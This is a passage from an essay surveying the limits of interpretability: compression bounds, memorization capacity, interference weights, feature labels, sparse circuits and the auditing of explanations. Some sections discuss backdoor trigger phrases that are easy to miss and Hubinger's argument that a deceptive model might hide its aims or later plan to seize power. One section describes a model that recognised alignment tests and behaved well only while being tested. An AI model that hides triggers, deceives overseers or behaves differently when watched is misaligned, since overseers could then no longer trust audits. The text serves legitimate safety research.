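The theorem is secure because it follows almost directly from the definition of K, but it compares the explanation with the function, not with the file of weights. The weights of the modular addition network took 7.3 million bits. If the network answers every pair correctly, a program of under 500 bits computes the same function, and the theorem allows an explanation more than 14,000 times shorter than the weights. Rao writes that nobody can perfectly explain a model with a simpler representation than the model itself, which is true only if "the model" means the function.

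Nobody can compute K(f) for a large language model, but the weights set an upper limit on it, because the weights file and a short program to run it are enough to compute the function. Greenblatt's manual therefore needs at most about ten terabytes, and the theorem doesn't show that it needs anywhere near that much.

The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong a shorter explanation must be, beyond being wrong on at least one input. Suppose a function of 30 yes-or-no variables follows a one-line rule except in 1,000 arbitrary cases. An exact description has to identify those cases, which takes about 21,000 bits. The rule alone takes a few hundred bits and is wrong on about one input in a million.

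Behaviour with no pattern is very hard to summarise. Rao's argument shows that an explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of yes-or-no answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao also makes the stronger claim that this holds for nearly any explanation shorter than the table, which can't be right. An explanation could list three quarters of the answers and guess "no" for the rest. It would be a quarter shorter than the table and wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs.

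Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the quality of the model to the comparison. They prove that four things can't all hold together: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a computer can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

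surprise at the right answer + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

Each term is an average over questions, in bits. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the question.

This follows from a coding argument. A faithful explanation gives the model's probability for each answer. Using those probabilities, a standard code can specify the right answer in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The explanation and the code word together are enough to produce the right answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces it. If the right answers are complex and a good model usually gives them high probability, the code words are short, and the explanation has to contain most of the bits.

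Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts that matter. As it stands, the inequality is too weak to support this. It applies to one question at a time, and a program can produce any answer by printing it, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. For a model that writes 500-word answers, the inequality never requires an explanation longer than about 500 words, which is short enough for anyone to read.

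Treating a long list of questions as a single input repairs the argument. Suppose a million questions each have an answer containing 9 bits that nothing else predicts, and the model knows them all. Then the surprise is close to zero, the complexity is 9 million bits, and a faithful explanation of the model has to be about that long. The length comes from the unpredictability of the answers, since a million questions that one rule could answer would add almost nothing to it.

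### Counting the parts that explanations leave out

Some explanations look short only because they rely on something else. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, considers explanations that have to stand alone. Such an explanation must accept inputs and produce outputs, and people must be able to check it without access to the original model. The paper counts everything needed for this as part of the explanation:

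- decoders and adapters, which translate between the explanation's terms and real inputs and outputs
- region selectors, which determine which local explanation applies
- corrections for the cases the explanation gets wrong
- the certificate that lets someone check it

The paper defines a behaviour as a finite record of inputs and outputs, and proves that anyone with a complete package of this kind can turn it into a simulator of that behaviour. So the package can't be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the record. In experiments on a variety of models, explanations were much larger with their missing parts included than they first appeared. The paper advises researchers to "report the whole ledger, not just the visible artifact".

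Rao claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood it covers, but the proof omits the bits needed to store the explanation's numbers. Suppose a model's output changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between inputs, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Within 0.1 of a given input, a single number is a good enough explanation. Rao divides a larger neighbourhood into small regions, each with its own number. With ten input dimensions and a radius of 1, there could be around 10 billion of these numbers, and unless they follow a pattern, the explanation is mostly a table listing them.

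The dictionary for a layer of GPT-2 compresses that layer's activations, but it is larger than the layer itself. Its 25,000 entries contain 768 numbers each, or 19.2 million in all, while the layer has about 7 million weights. The dictionary can also only describe activations that GPT-2 has already computed, so a standalone explanation would need some account of how the earlier layers turn text into the dictionary's features.

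Selectors can also take many bits to describe. In the decomposed language model of Bushnaq and colleagues, each position in a text needs about 205 of 9,972 pieces. Listing which ones takes about 1,400 bits per position, so a list covering a million positions would take 1.4 billion bits. That is more than the matrices the pieces describe, which hold about 900 million bits at 32 bits per weight. A rule for choosing the pieces would replace the list, but the explanation would then have to include the rule. In earlier work, the same team trained a second network to choose the pieces, and nobody has explained that network.

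This objection is strong against anyone who presents a sparse account as a short account of the whole model, but weaker against the microscope view. An auditor normally has the model and can run it, so an attribution graph can use attention patterns and error terms taken from the original run. The graph doesn't need to predict what the model would do on another prompt. Someone who wants to discard the model and reason from the explanation alone has to count everything the explanation depends on as part of its length.

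Accepting a few mistakes can make an explanation of a single decision much shorter. Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant's identity is confirmed and at least 35 of 100 minor checks pass. An explanation that guarantees approval has to name 36 facts, the confirmed identity and 35 passed checks. But if each check passes half the time, independently of the others, "the identity was confirmed" predicts approval correctly in more than 999 cases out of 1,000. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations*, a 2021 paper, studies such approximate explanations and observes that exact ones are generally much longer. Exact explanations are also harder to check, because an auditor who didn't know how the program worked would have to run it on all 2⁶⁵ combinations of the checks left out.

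The short explanation is complete for someone who can tolerate one mistake in a thousand. If they also need to know when it fails, the explanation has to include the exceptions, and how much shorter it is than a full account depends on how simple those exceptions are.

### Short programs that nobody can run

All these limits are too generous in one respect, because they are based on the shortest program, however slow it is. Since the rules of chess fit on a page, a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, but it would never finish in practice. A network that plays very well in a fraction of a second needs millions of weights. Under Kolmogorov complexity, the short program would count as an explanation of perfect play, although nobody could use it to find a single move. Suzuki and Wang leave running time to future work.

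Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put a time limit into the measure. In the form that *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives, they choose the program P that minimises

length of P + expected surprise at the data given P

among programs that finish within a time T. This is the minimum description length principle with a deadline, and the length of the winning program is called the epiplexity of the data. A tighter deadline can make the best program longer, because it may have to store results that a slower program would work out.

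A training run gives a rough estimate of how long a description of the finished model would be. The estimate is the total surprise, in bits, of each piece of text when the model first processed it, minus the total surprise of the same text under the finished model. If a model trains on 10 billion tokens with an average surprise of 5.5 bits per token, and the average under the finished model is 5 bits, the estimate is 5 billion bits, or about 600 megabytes, regardless of the size of the weight file.

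*From Entropy to Epiplexity* cautions that both sums are only upper limits on the quantities they stand for, so the difference between them may be too high or too low. It also cautions that the argument implies a program of about that length exists, but the program might not meet the deadline.

### How much a network stores

Another way to measure how much information a network's weights contain is to train it on data with no pattern. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Because the sequences were random, a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model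 with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 doubled the size of the file but raised the average capacity by only about 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower limits on what the weights could contain, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

Other set-ups give lower figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of made-up facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". With 1,560 facts or more, that model stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. Their main result is that the network's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But every new entity also adds a row to the embedding table, which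 holds a list of numbers for each token, and in the largest test that table held 99% of all the parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

At 16 bits per weight, a ten-terabyte model has 5 trillion parameters. The table shows how much memorised information it would hold at each of these rates.

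| Measurement | What the networks memorised | Bits per parameter | Held by 5 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 0.5 terabytes |
| Basareh and colleagues | Made-up facts | 2.04 to 2.19 | 1.3 terabytes |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random sequences | 3.51 | 2.2 terabytes |

On these figures, between 5% and 22% of the file is information from training. Greenblatt's manual would shrink from 10 million books to between 500,000 and 2.2 million, not counting any further shortening from the use of human concepts. This is a long extrapolation, since the networks that Morris and colleagues filled with random data had at most about 20 million parameters.

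The rest of the file may still matter to an exact explanation. Random differences left over from the start of training can slightly change the probabilities of the model's outputs, and a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense has to reproduce even those changes. If a very small error is allowed, the explanation can leave them out. This may be the way to shorten it with the least loss, because few people would want an account of the noise.

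### Rules and facts

A model that has memorised random sequences has no short explanation, but a model trained on real text may have one. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up around 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of that text, so it can't have kept most of it word for word. In their experiments on real text, models trained on small datasets memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to learn patterns that many passages share and retained less about each passage.

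Basareh and colleagues tested the effect of rules by building them into some of their made-up facts. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does. In another, two relations combined into a third, as "mother of" and "parent of" combine into "grandmother of". With 360 or more facts, models needed less width for these datasets than for the same number of random facts. This advantage appeared only when the researchers tuned the training carefully. When they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, the models needed the same width for all three kinds of data. Training can therefore fail to use a rule that is present in the data, and an explanation of the resulting network can't then use that rule either.

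In large models, rules and facts seem to follow different trends. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, chosen so that nobody could work out the answers by reasoning. A typical question is when an institution was founded. If the plausible range is about 500 years, the answer carries about 9 bits of information. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

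Li then asked whether newer models knew more facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, the improvement was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have been finding ways to fit more reasoning into the same number of parameters, but not more facts such as founding years.

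This supports the compression view for skills. If a small model can do what used to take a large one, the skill has a shorter description than the large model's weights suggested. But the large model may not use the shorter method, and some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may come from training aimed at questions like those in the test. For facts, the finding supports the lower bounds. An exact account of a model that knows a hundred million unrelated facts of 9 bits each has to include 900 million bits, about as much text as a hundred copies of *Moby Dick*. If only the facts were hard to compress, the full manual might be much shorter than Greenblatt's estimate of 10 million copies.

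Readers may already know some of those facts. The length of a description depends on the programming language, but Rao points out that changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for complex enough functions. That fixed amount is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If one language comes with an encyclopaedia, the translation program could be gigabytes long, which is not negligible for any explanation a person might read. Greenblatt's factor of 100 for human concepts is a guess at how much shorter a description can be when readers already have those concepts.

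Suppose one part of a model stores the founding years of 100,000 cities and towns. Listing them all takes 900,000 bits. If the reader has an encyclopaedia, the manual can refer to it for the correct years and list only the model's mistakes. But Li found wrong answers to as many as 37% to 47% of questions about founding years. If 40% of the stored years are wrong, marking which ones takes about 97,000 bits and giving the wrong years takes another 360,000, so using the encyclopaedia shortens the description by only about half.

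The description "It stores facts about cities" takes about 220 bits, but it leaves out the facts themselves, so it can't predict what the model will answer about a particular city. Whether that matters depends, as Sharkey told Greenblatt, on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to correct the founding year of one town needs the entry for that town. An auditor who wants to find out how the model decides whether to obey an instruction may need only the short description to rule this part out and look elsewhere. But if one of the 100,000 entries is really a trigger phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions, an auditor who relies on that description will miss it.

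## Whether understood parts add up to an understood whole

A dictionary of 34 million features has about 580 trillion pairs of features. Listing the features is feasible because the work grows in proportion to their number, but the list is enough only if very few of the pairs matter. If each feature had 100 connections that affect what the model does, an auditor would have 3.4 billion connections to read. At ten seconds each, that would take 4,700 working years, which is too long for people but perhaps not for computers. If every feature influenced every other one a little, the auditor could not predict their combined effect even with perfect labels. Something similar happened with AlgZoo's 432-weight network, where knowing what five neurons do was not enough to calculate the network's accuracy.

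### Connections that serve no purpose

Superposition makes it hard to tell which connections matter. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features overlap, the weights between them have to overlap too. Suppose five features share two dimensions, their directions form a regular pentagon, and the network only has to copy each feature from its input to its output. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of strength 1 to itself, and the other 20 connections would be zero. But the connection between two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0.31 for neighbours, 72 degrees apart, and −0.81 for non-neighbours. Olah and colleagues call these 20 connections interference weights, because they exist only as a result of the features sharing two dimensions.

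The network can usually cancel this interference. Its output units turn negative values into zero, and a small negative offset cancels a stray 0.31. But if both neighbours of a feature are fully active at once, the feature receives 0.62 and may activate even though it is absent from the input. This seldom happens when each feature is rare, but someone could search for inputs that cause it. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a network fail.

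In a toy network, researchers know which connections ought to exist. Olah and colleagues trained two such networks from different random starts, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other. In a more realistic toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interfering weights had similar sizes, so ignoring small weights would not reliably filter out interference. A more reliable test is to delete each connection and see whether the network gets worse. This would take too much computation for a large model, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. The researchers worry that they will eventually need billions of features, and one billion features would have 10¹⁸ connections.

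They suspect that alignment work can mostly ignore interference, though they aren't fully convinced. That probably depends on what the auditor wants to know. If training has given a model a hidden goal, the connections that serve the goal should be real ones, not interference. But an auditor who wants to know whether any input at all could produce some behaviour can't ignore interference, because an input might produce the behaviour through it.

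Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same thing in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between readable things, such as words, positions, transcoder features and predicted words. The strongest direct connection from the word piece "IN" to any prediction is to "utions", yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

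Turner and colleagues sorted the connections by estimating how much each one changes the model's predictions on average. They then deleted the ones with the least effect and measured the prediction error in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The intact model's error was about 3.3 nats per token by the end of training.

| Connections kept | Number | Increase in error, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
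| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | large |

Most connections could therefore be removed with little effect on the predictions. In a random sample, 48% of connections helped the predictions on average, but many helped only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most useful 2.4% provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. Someone who holds the compression view would say that this isn't yet an explanation. On the enumerative view, the length is no objection, but it is discouraging that even a one-layer model needs millions of connections.

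Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from their choice of parts. The same model might need far fewer connections if its parts were, for example, languages or parts of speech instead of single words. They also suggest that researchers could recognise a better set of parts by checking whether nearly all its connections are useless or harmful. But like the adjusted weights of Ameisen and colleagues, their measure depends on ordinary text, so it would miss a connection that matters only after a rare trigger phrase.

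Researchers have had more success within narrow subjects. In 2025 Anthropic researchers looked only at features that are active when a model adds two numbers below 100, and most of the connections among these features made sense. For instance, one feature is for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, another is for 7 and 8, and both feed features that promote answers ending in 5. There are only 10,000 such sums, so the researchers could see exactly when each feature was active. For most of the model, they found the connections that hold across all inputs hard to understand, partly because of interference and partly because the method doesn't explain how attention moves information between words.

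### Harmless parts and harmful behaviour

Even if someone solved the problem of interference, the list would still depend on an assumption that critics call the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes with is a direction in its activations, and each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but finding many readable features doesn't show that networks compute only with such features.

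A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The variable has an exact role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If networks have variables like this, someone who looked only at the texts that activate one would be puzzled, because people can understand these variables only after they understand the procedure. The enumerative plan works in the opposite order, starting with the features and assembling them into circuits.

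Some of a network's knowledge may not correspond to any feature. A chess network can always move its knights legally without containing a part that represents the rule for knight moves. If it did contain one, another part would have to apply the rule. Not every part that applies a rule can need a further rule to guide it, so at some point the network must simply behave in the right way. Critics also point out that labelling a feature can leave its mechanism unexplained. Saying that a model has a feature for Arabic does little to explain how it recognises Arabic, because the feature might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar, which would require very different mechanisms.

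In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) applies this kind of doubt to safety. Like Elhage and colleagues, Segerie notes that a part responding to something dangerous, such as a gun, may only help the network recognise it. Segerie also compares features to atoms, because the danger of individual atoms is a poor guide to the danger of what they form together. The properties that worry people, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to flatter, belong to the model's behaviour as a whole. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of features for the date, its location and what its users need, and an auditor who removed them all would make the model much less useful.

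For example, suppose a hiring program has features for an applicant's postcode, for long commutes and for employees who leave within a year. All three have accurate labels, and none looks harmful. If people with long commutes tend to leave early, the program may learn to mark down distant postcodes, and in some cities this would exclude most applicants from one ethnic group.

Defenders can answer that they never meant to judge features one at a time. Elhage and colleagues had already applied the claim in their footnote to the circuits that features take part in, and an auditor who followed the connections would find that postcodes lower an applicant's rank. Segerie considers the circuit version the same strategy restated. That seems too hasty, because a list of features leaves out the connection from postcode to rank. But including connections does bring back the problem of the 580 trillion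 pairs.

The connection may not be enough either. To recognise it as discrimination, the auditor has to know who lives where, and the program may not contain that information. Segerie makes a similar point with a system that follows whatever it finds in a recipe book, so its behaviour depends on the book. This is a good objection to any safety argument based only on a model's internals, including one that uses a short explanation. For example, "The program prefers short commutes" is a short account of the hiring program, but it omits the harm.

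Deception is the hardest case for a list of understood parts. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory-cleaning robot has no plan for the jungle, but it might work one out when the chance came. Defenders of the list have some evidence that bad aims can show up as identifiable parts, such as the features for a reward model's biases that Lindsey and colleagues found, but in that experiment the aim was already in use. A list would not contain a plan that doesn't exist yet, although it might contain the general abilities the model would use to construct one.

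Dictionaries can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. If only some of a model's computation divides into readable features, dictionaries can still help researchers find a problem. But they can't support a claim that begins "for all features", because the dangerous computation may be in the part that doesn't divide this way.

### Labels that each look right

Replacing part of a network with the labels that describe it is one way to test whether those labels add up to an understood whole. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder to imitate the main processing layer in the model's sixth block. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active on each token. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each feature in the usual way.

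Next they removed the half of the transcoder that decides which features are active. In its place, the language model Llama 3 8B read a feature's description and a passage of text, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. They fed the ratings for all 32,768 features into the other half of the transcoder, and fed its output back into Pythia. If the descriptions were good enough, Pythia should have predicted text about as well as before. Testing 10,000 passages took 327 million ratings.

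Llama predicted far too often that features were active, so Paulo and Belrose adjusted each feature's ratings to match how often and how strongly it is active in real text, and kept only the 32 highest. They measured the damage by finding the point in Pythia's training when it had predicted the passages equally badly.

| What replaced the layer | Share of Pythia's training that gives a similar error |
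|---|---|
| The transcoder | 25% |
| The transcoder, run from adjusted ratings | 10–15% |
| Nothing (the layer's output set to zero) | about the same |
| The transcoder, run from unadjusted ratings | almost none |

Using the descriptions therefore worked about as well as removing the layer. When Paulo and Belrose replaced a random subset of the features, the model did worse than when they deleted those features. A similar test with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results. The rewritten model beat the model without the layer when they used a more accurate adjustment, based on the features' true activity. Paulo and Belrose expect that ratings for ten times as many passages would have allowed an equally good adjustment, but this was too expensive to try.

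The descriptions failed mainly because they were too broad. Only 32 of the 32,768 features are active on any token. Even if Llama had correctly classified 99% of the inactive features, it would still have marked more than 300 of them as active, about ten times the number that really were. It classified only about 80% correctly, so it wrongly marked around 6,500 features as active on each token.

A feature's label can do well in a standard test even if most of its positive predictions would be wrong in ordinary text. Paulo and Belrose scored each label on 100 passages where the feature was active and 100 where it wasn't. A label that was right on 80% of each kind would score 160 out of 200. But the average feature is active on only one token in 1,024, so at the same accuracy, only about one in 260 of the label's positive predictions in ordinary text would be correct. Someone reading a dictionary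 of these labels would find many of them plausible, but could still make very bad predictions using all of them together.

Even experts mislabel features. The Anthropic researchers who studied addition at first thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because the example texts had that in common. The feature actually responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The wrong label correctly predicts that the feature responds to 16 plus 29, but it also predicts a response to 17 plus 28, which doesn't occur.

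The experiment used a small model, one-sentence descriptions of features and a reader that is weak by current standards, so better descriptions would probably improve the results. The results also don't show whether a description was bad or the feature has no good description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) later introduced tests of a feature's interpretability that don't require a description of it.

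### Different dictionaries, different parts

The parts also change with the size of the dictionary because of feature splitting. A small dictionary may have separate entries for colours and shapes, while a larger one may have an entry for each combination, such as "red circle". Every entry in both will be readable. Leask and others reported in 2025 that dictionaries of different sizes divide the same model into different units.

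Anthropic researchers met the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve prompts they had written for the model to complete with the word "during", but each feature was active on only some of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. Sometimes a specific feature activates in place of a general one, so the general feature covers only something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles".

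An auditor who wants to show that "the deception feature" plays no part in a model's reports to its users has to ask which dictionary the feature comes from. A small dictionary may have one feature for deception in general. A large one may have 50, for bluffing at cards, tax fraud and so on, and still miss some type of deception. Having several correct ways to divide something up isn't always a problem, since people can describe a country by its counties or by its river basins. But unlike counties, which cover all the land, a dictionary leaves some of the activations unexplained.

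### Training a model whose parts add up

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks to be easier to take apart, rather than looking for good parts in a finished network. They forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest in every matrix after each training step, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, which limits how much it can mix unrelated things.

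The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks that require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the model was held at its average value. The circuits had to reach an error of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, they were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the circuit's task.

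The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second one's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, counts how deeply lists are nested. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets instead of one. Someone who knows this can predict that the model will fail on longer lists, because the same brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average falls. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the complete model failed as predicted. So did ordinary models of similar ability. Supporters of the compression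 view would hope for this kind of result, since a description of a few lines predicted behaviour on inputs that nobody had tested.

Each of these successes concerns a single task. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are encouraged that the number is so small, but the other 32 presumably do something on other inputs, and some of the nodes have other meanings elsewhere. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tested single weights on the whole range of training text. A language model wrote a short account of when each weight matters, and the researchers checked it on new text. The accounts held up for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and for 5% to 9% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 65%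 of the nonzero weights in the sparse models lack an account that holds up.

The other limit is the compute and labor the method takes. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each circuit they studied took about a day to work out by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Leo Gao's 2025 forum post about the work, asked how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve many more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results from training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at every layer, so that researchers could study the sparse model in place of the ordinary one.

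Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori invented a task in which the correct next word after "when rita went to the woods," is "when", or "is" if the name is male. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

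Drori also used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The final pronoun can be predicted by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Both rules work on the sentences Drori used to search for circuits, which always had one male and one female name. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works, and the full model was right 81% of the time. The search met its target in 77 of 100 runs, but often returned a circuit that followed only the second rule. These circuits were small, readable and accurate on the test sentences, but they didn't describe what the model was doing.

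Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori's version also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. In a reply, someone who works on splitting up weights explained that, in a large network, the search can delete parts that matter as long as their effects happen to cancel. The suggested remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to delete, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. A set of parts therefore adds up to the whole only if the other parts can be left out in any combination, and checking this takes a lot of computation.

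### Explaining one decision at a time

A person refused a loan may want to know why, but not need an account of every decision the bank makes. Several popular methods explain single decisions. A gradient explanation shows how the output would respond to tiny changes in each input. A counterfactual identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the decision nearly always stays the same, and SHAP divides credit for the output among the inputs.

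Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked what an explanation of a single decision reveals about the program as a whole. They start with all the functions the program might be computing. Learning the program's decision on one input rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well functions from the set can fit random labels.

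By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if we know only that the function is smooth, because some smooth function fits any slope at one point and any list of values at other points. Counterfactuals are also uninformative in this setting, as are SHAP values and anchors for decision trees of unlimited depth. To learn something, we have to assume more. For example, if we know that the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, extending the line from our point gives an error of at most 0.005 at a distance of 0.1. Limiting a tree's depth also helps. The provider could also guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that pointwise explanations can't explain arbitrarily complex functions, however good the method.

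They studied methods that relate a model's inputs to its outputs, so their theorems don't apply directly to attribution graphs, which show intermediate steps that researchers can test by intervention. The general difficulty remains, because a graph for one prompt is evidence about another only if the model uses the same mechanism for both. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, but wants someone to look for cases where the graphs wrongly predict the model's behaviour on new prompts.

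If an explanation is guaranteed to hold across a region, somebody has to check the guarantee. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who can't see inside the model. The auditor gets a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation made up of a region and a simple rule that is supposed to hold there. To check the rules, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside the regions. If each region covers a share λ of all cases, the data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Checking a region that covers one loan applicant in a million therefore takes on the order of a million applicants.

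With many inputs, the regions can be far smaller than that. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. At any point on the outer sphere, a straight-line rule either is wrong on at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion.

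The limit applies to customers, or to a campaign group that pools the letters they get from the bank. An auditor who has the model can check any explanation they choose by generating as many cases as they like inside its region. But if each explanation covers a billionth of the cases, a million explanations cover at most a thousandth of them.

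## Finding, watching for and removing a behaviour

In their exchange about a manual of ten million books, Lee Sharkey told Ryan Greenblatt that how accurate an explanation must be depends on its use. To audit a model for deception, it might be enough to identify the circuits for deception and detect when they are active, which could mean explaining only 0.0001% of the network. A method that keeps working after developers have trained the model against it might need to explain 99.99% or more.

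On Greenblatt's scale of ten million books, 0.0001% is ten books. One person could read those in a month, but would have to find them first. Sharkey's figure doesn't include that search, which can be most of the work in an audit.

High coverage can also be less reassuring than it looks. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older discussion among researchers, one participant considered an explanation that accounts for 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to a baseline that uses only word frequencies. By a rough estimate, a model that worked as the explanation describes would be no better than the earlier GPT-3.5. The explanation might therefore cover what the weaker model could already do and omit whatever made the stronger one dangerous. The reply was that the two models differ mainly in a few crucial places, where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, an auditor could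 study those places first. But someone in the discussion also guessed that the enumerative plan would need about 99.9% coverage.

### Two programmes for the field

Neel Nanda, whose 2023 study recovered a network's algorithm for modular addition, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has given up on reverse engineering whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team recommend choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt and reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

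Their main example is an audit from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a company report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations, called a steering vector, that represented being in a test. When they subtracted this vector while the model was running, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the case to argue that researchers should judge their methods on concrete tasks.

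If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda's team don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check.

They gave up the larger aim partly because dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. Also, when researchers delete one part of a network, other parts tend to compensate and hide what it did. The team thinks networks have some prominent structure that people can read and many less prominent, messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the rest.

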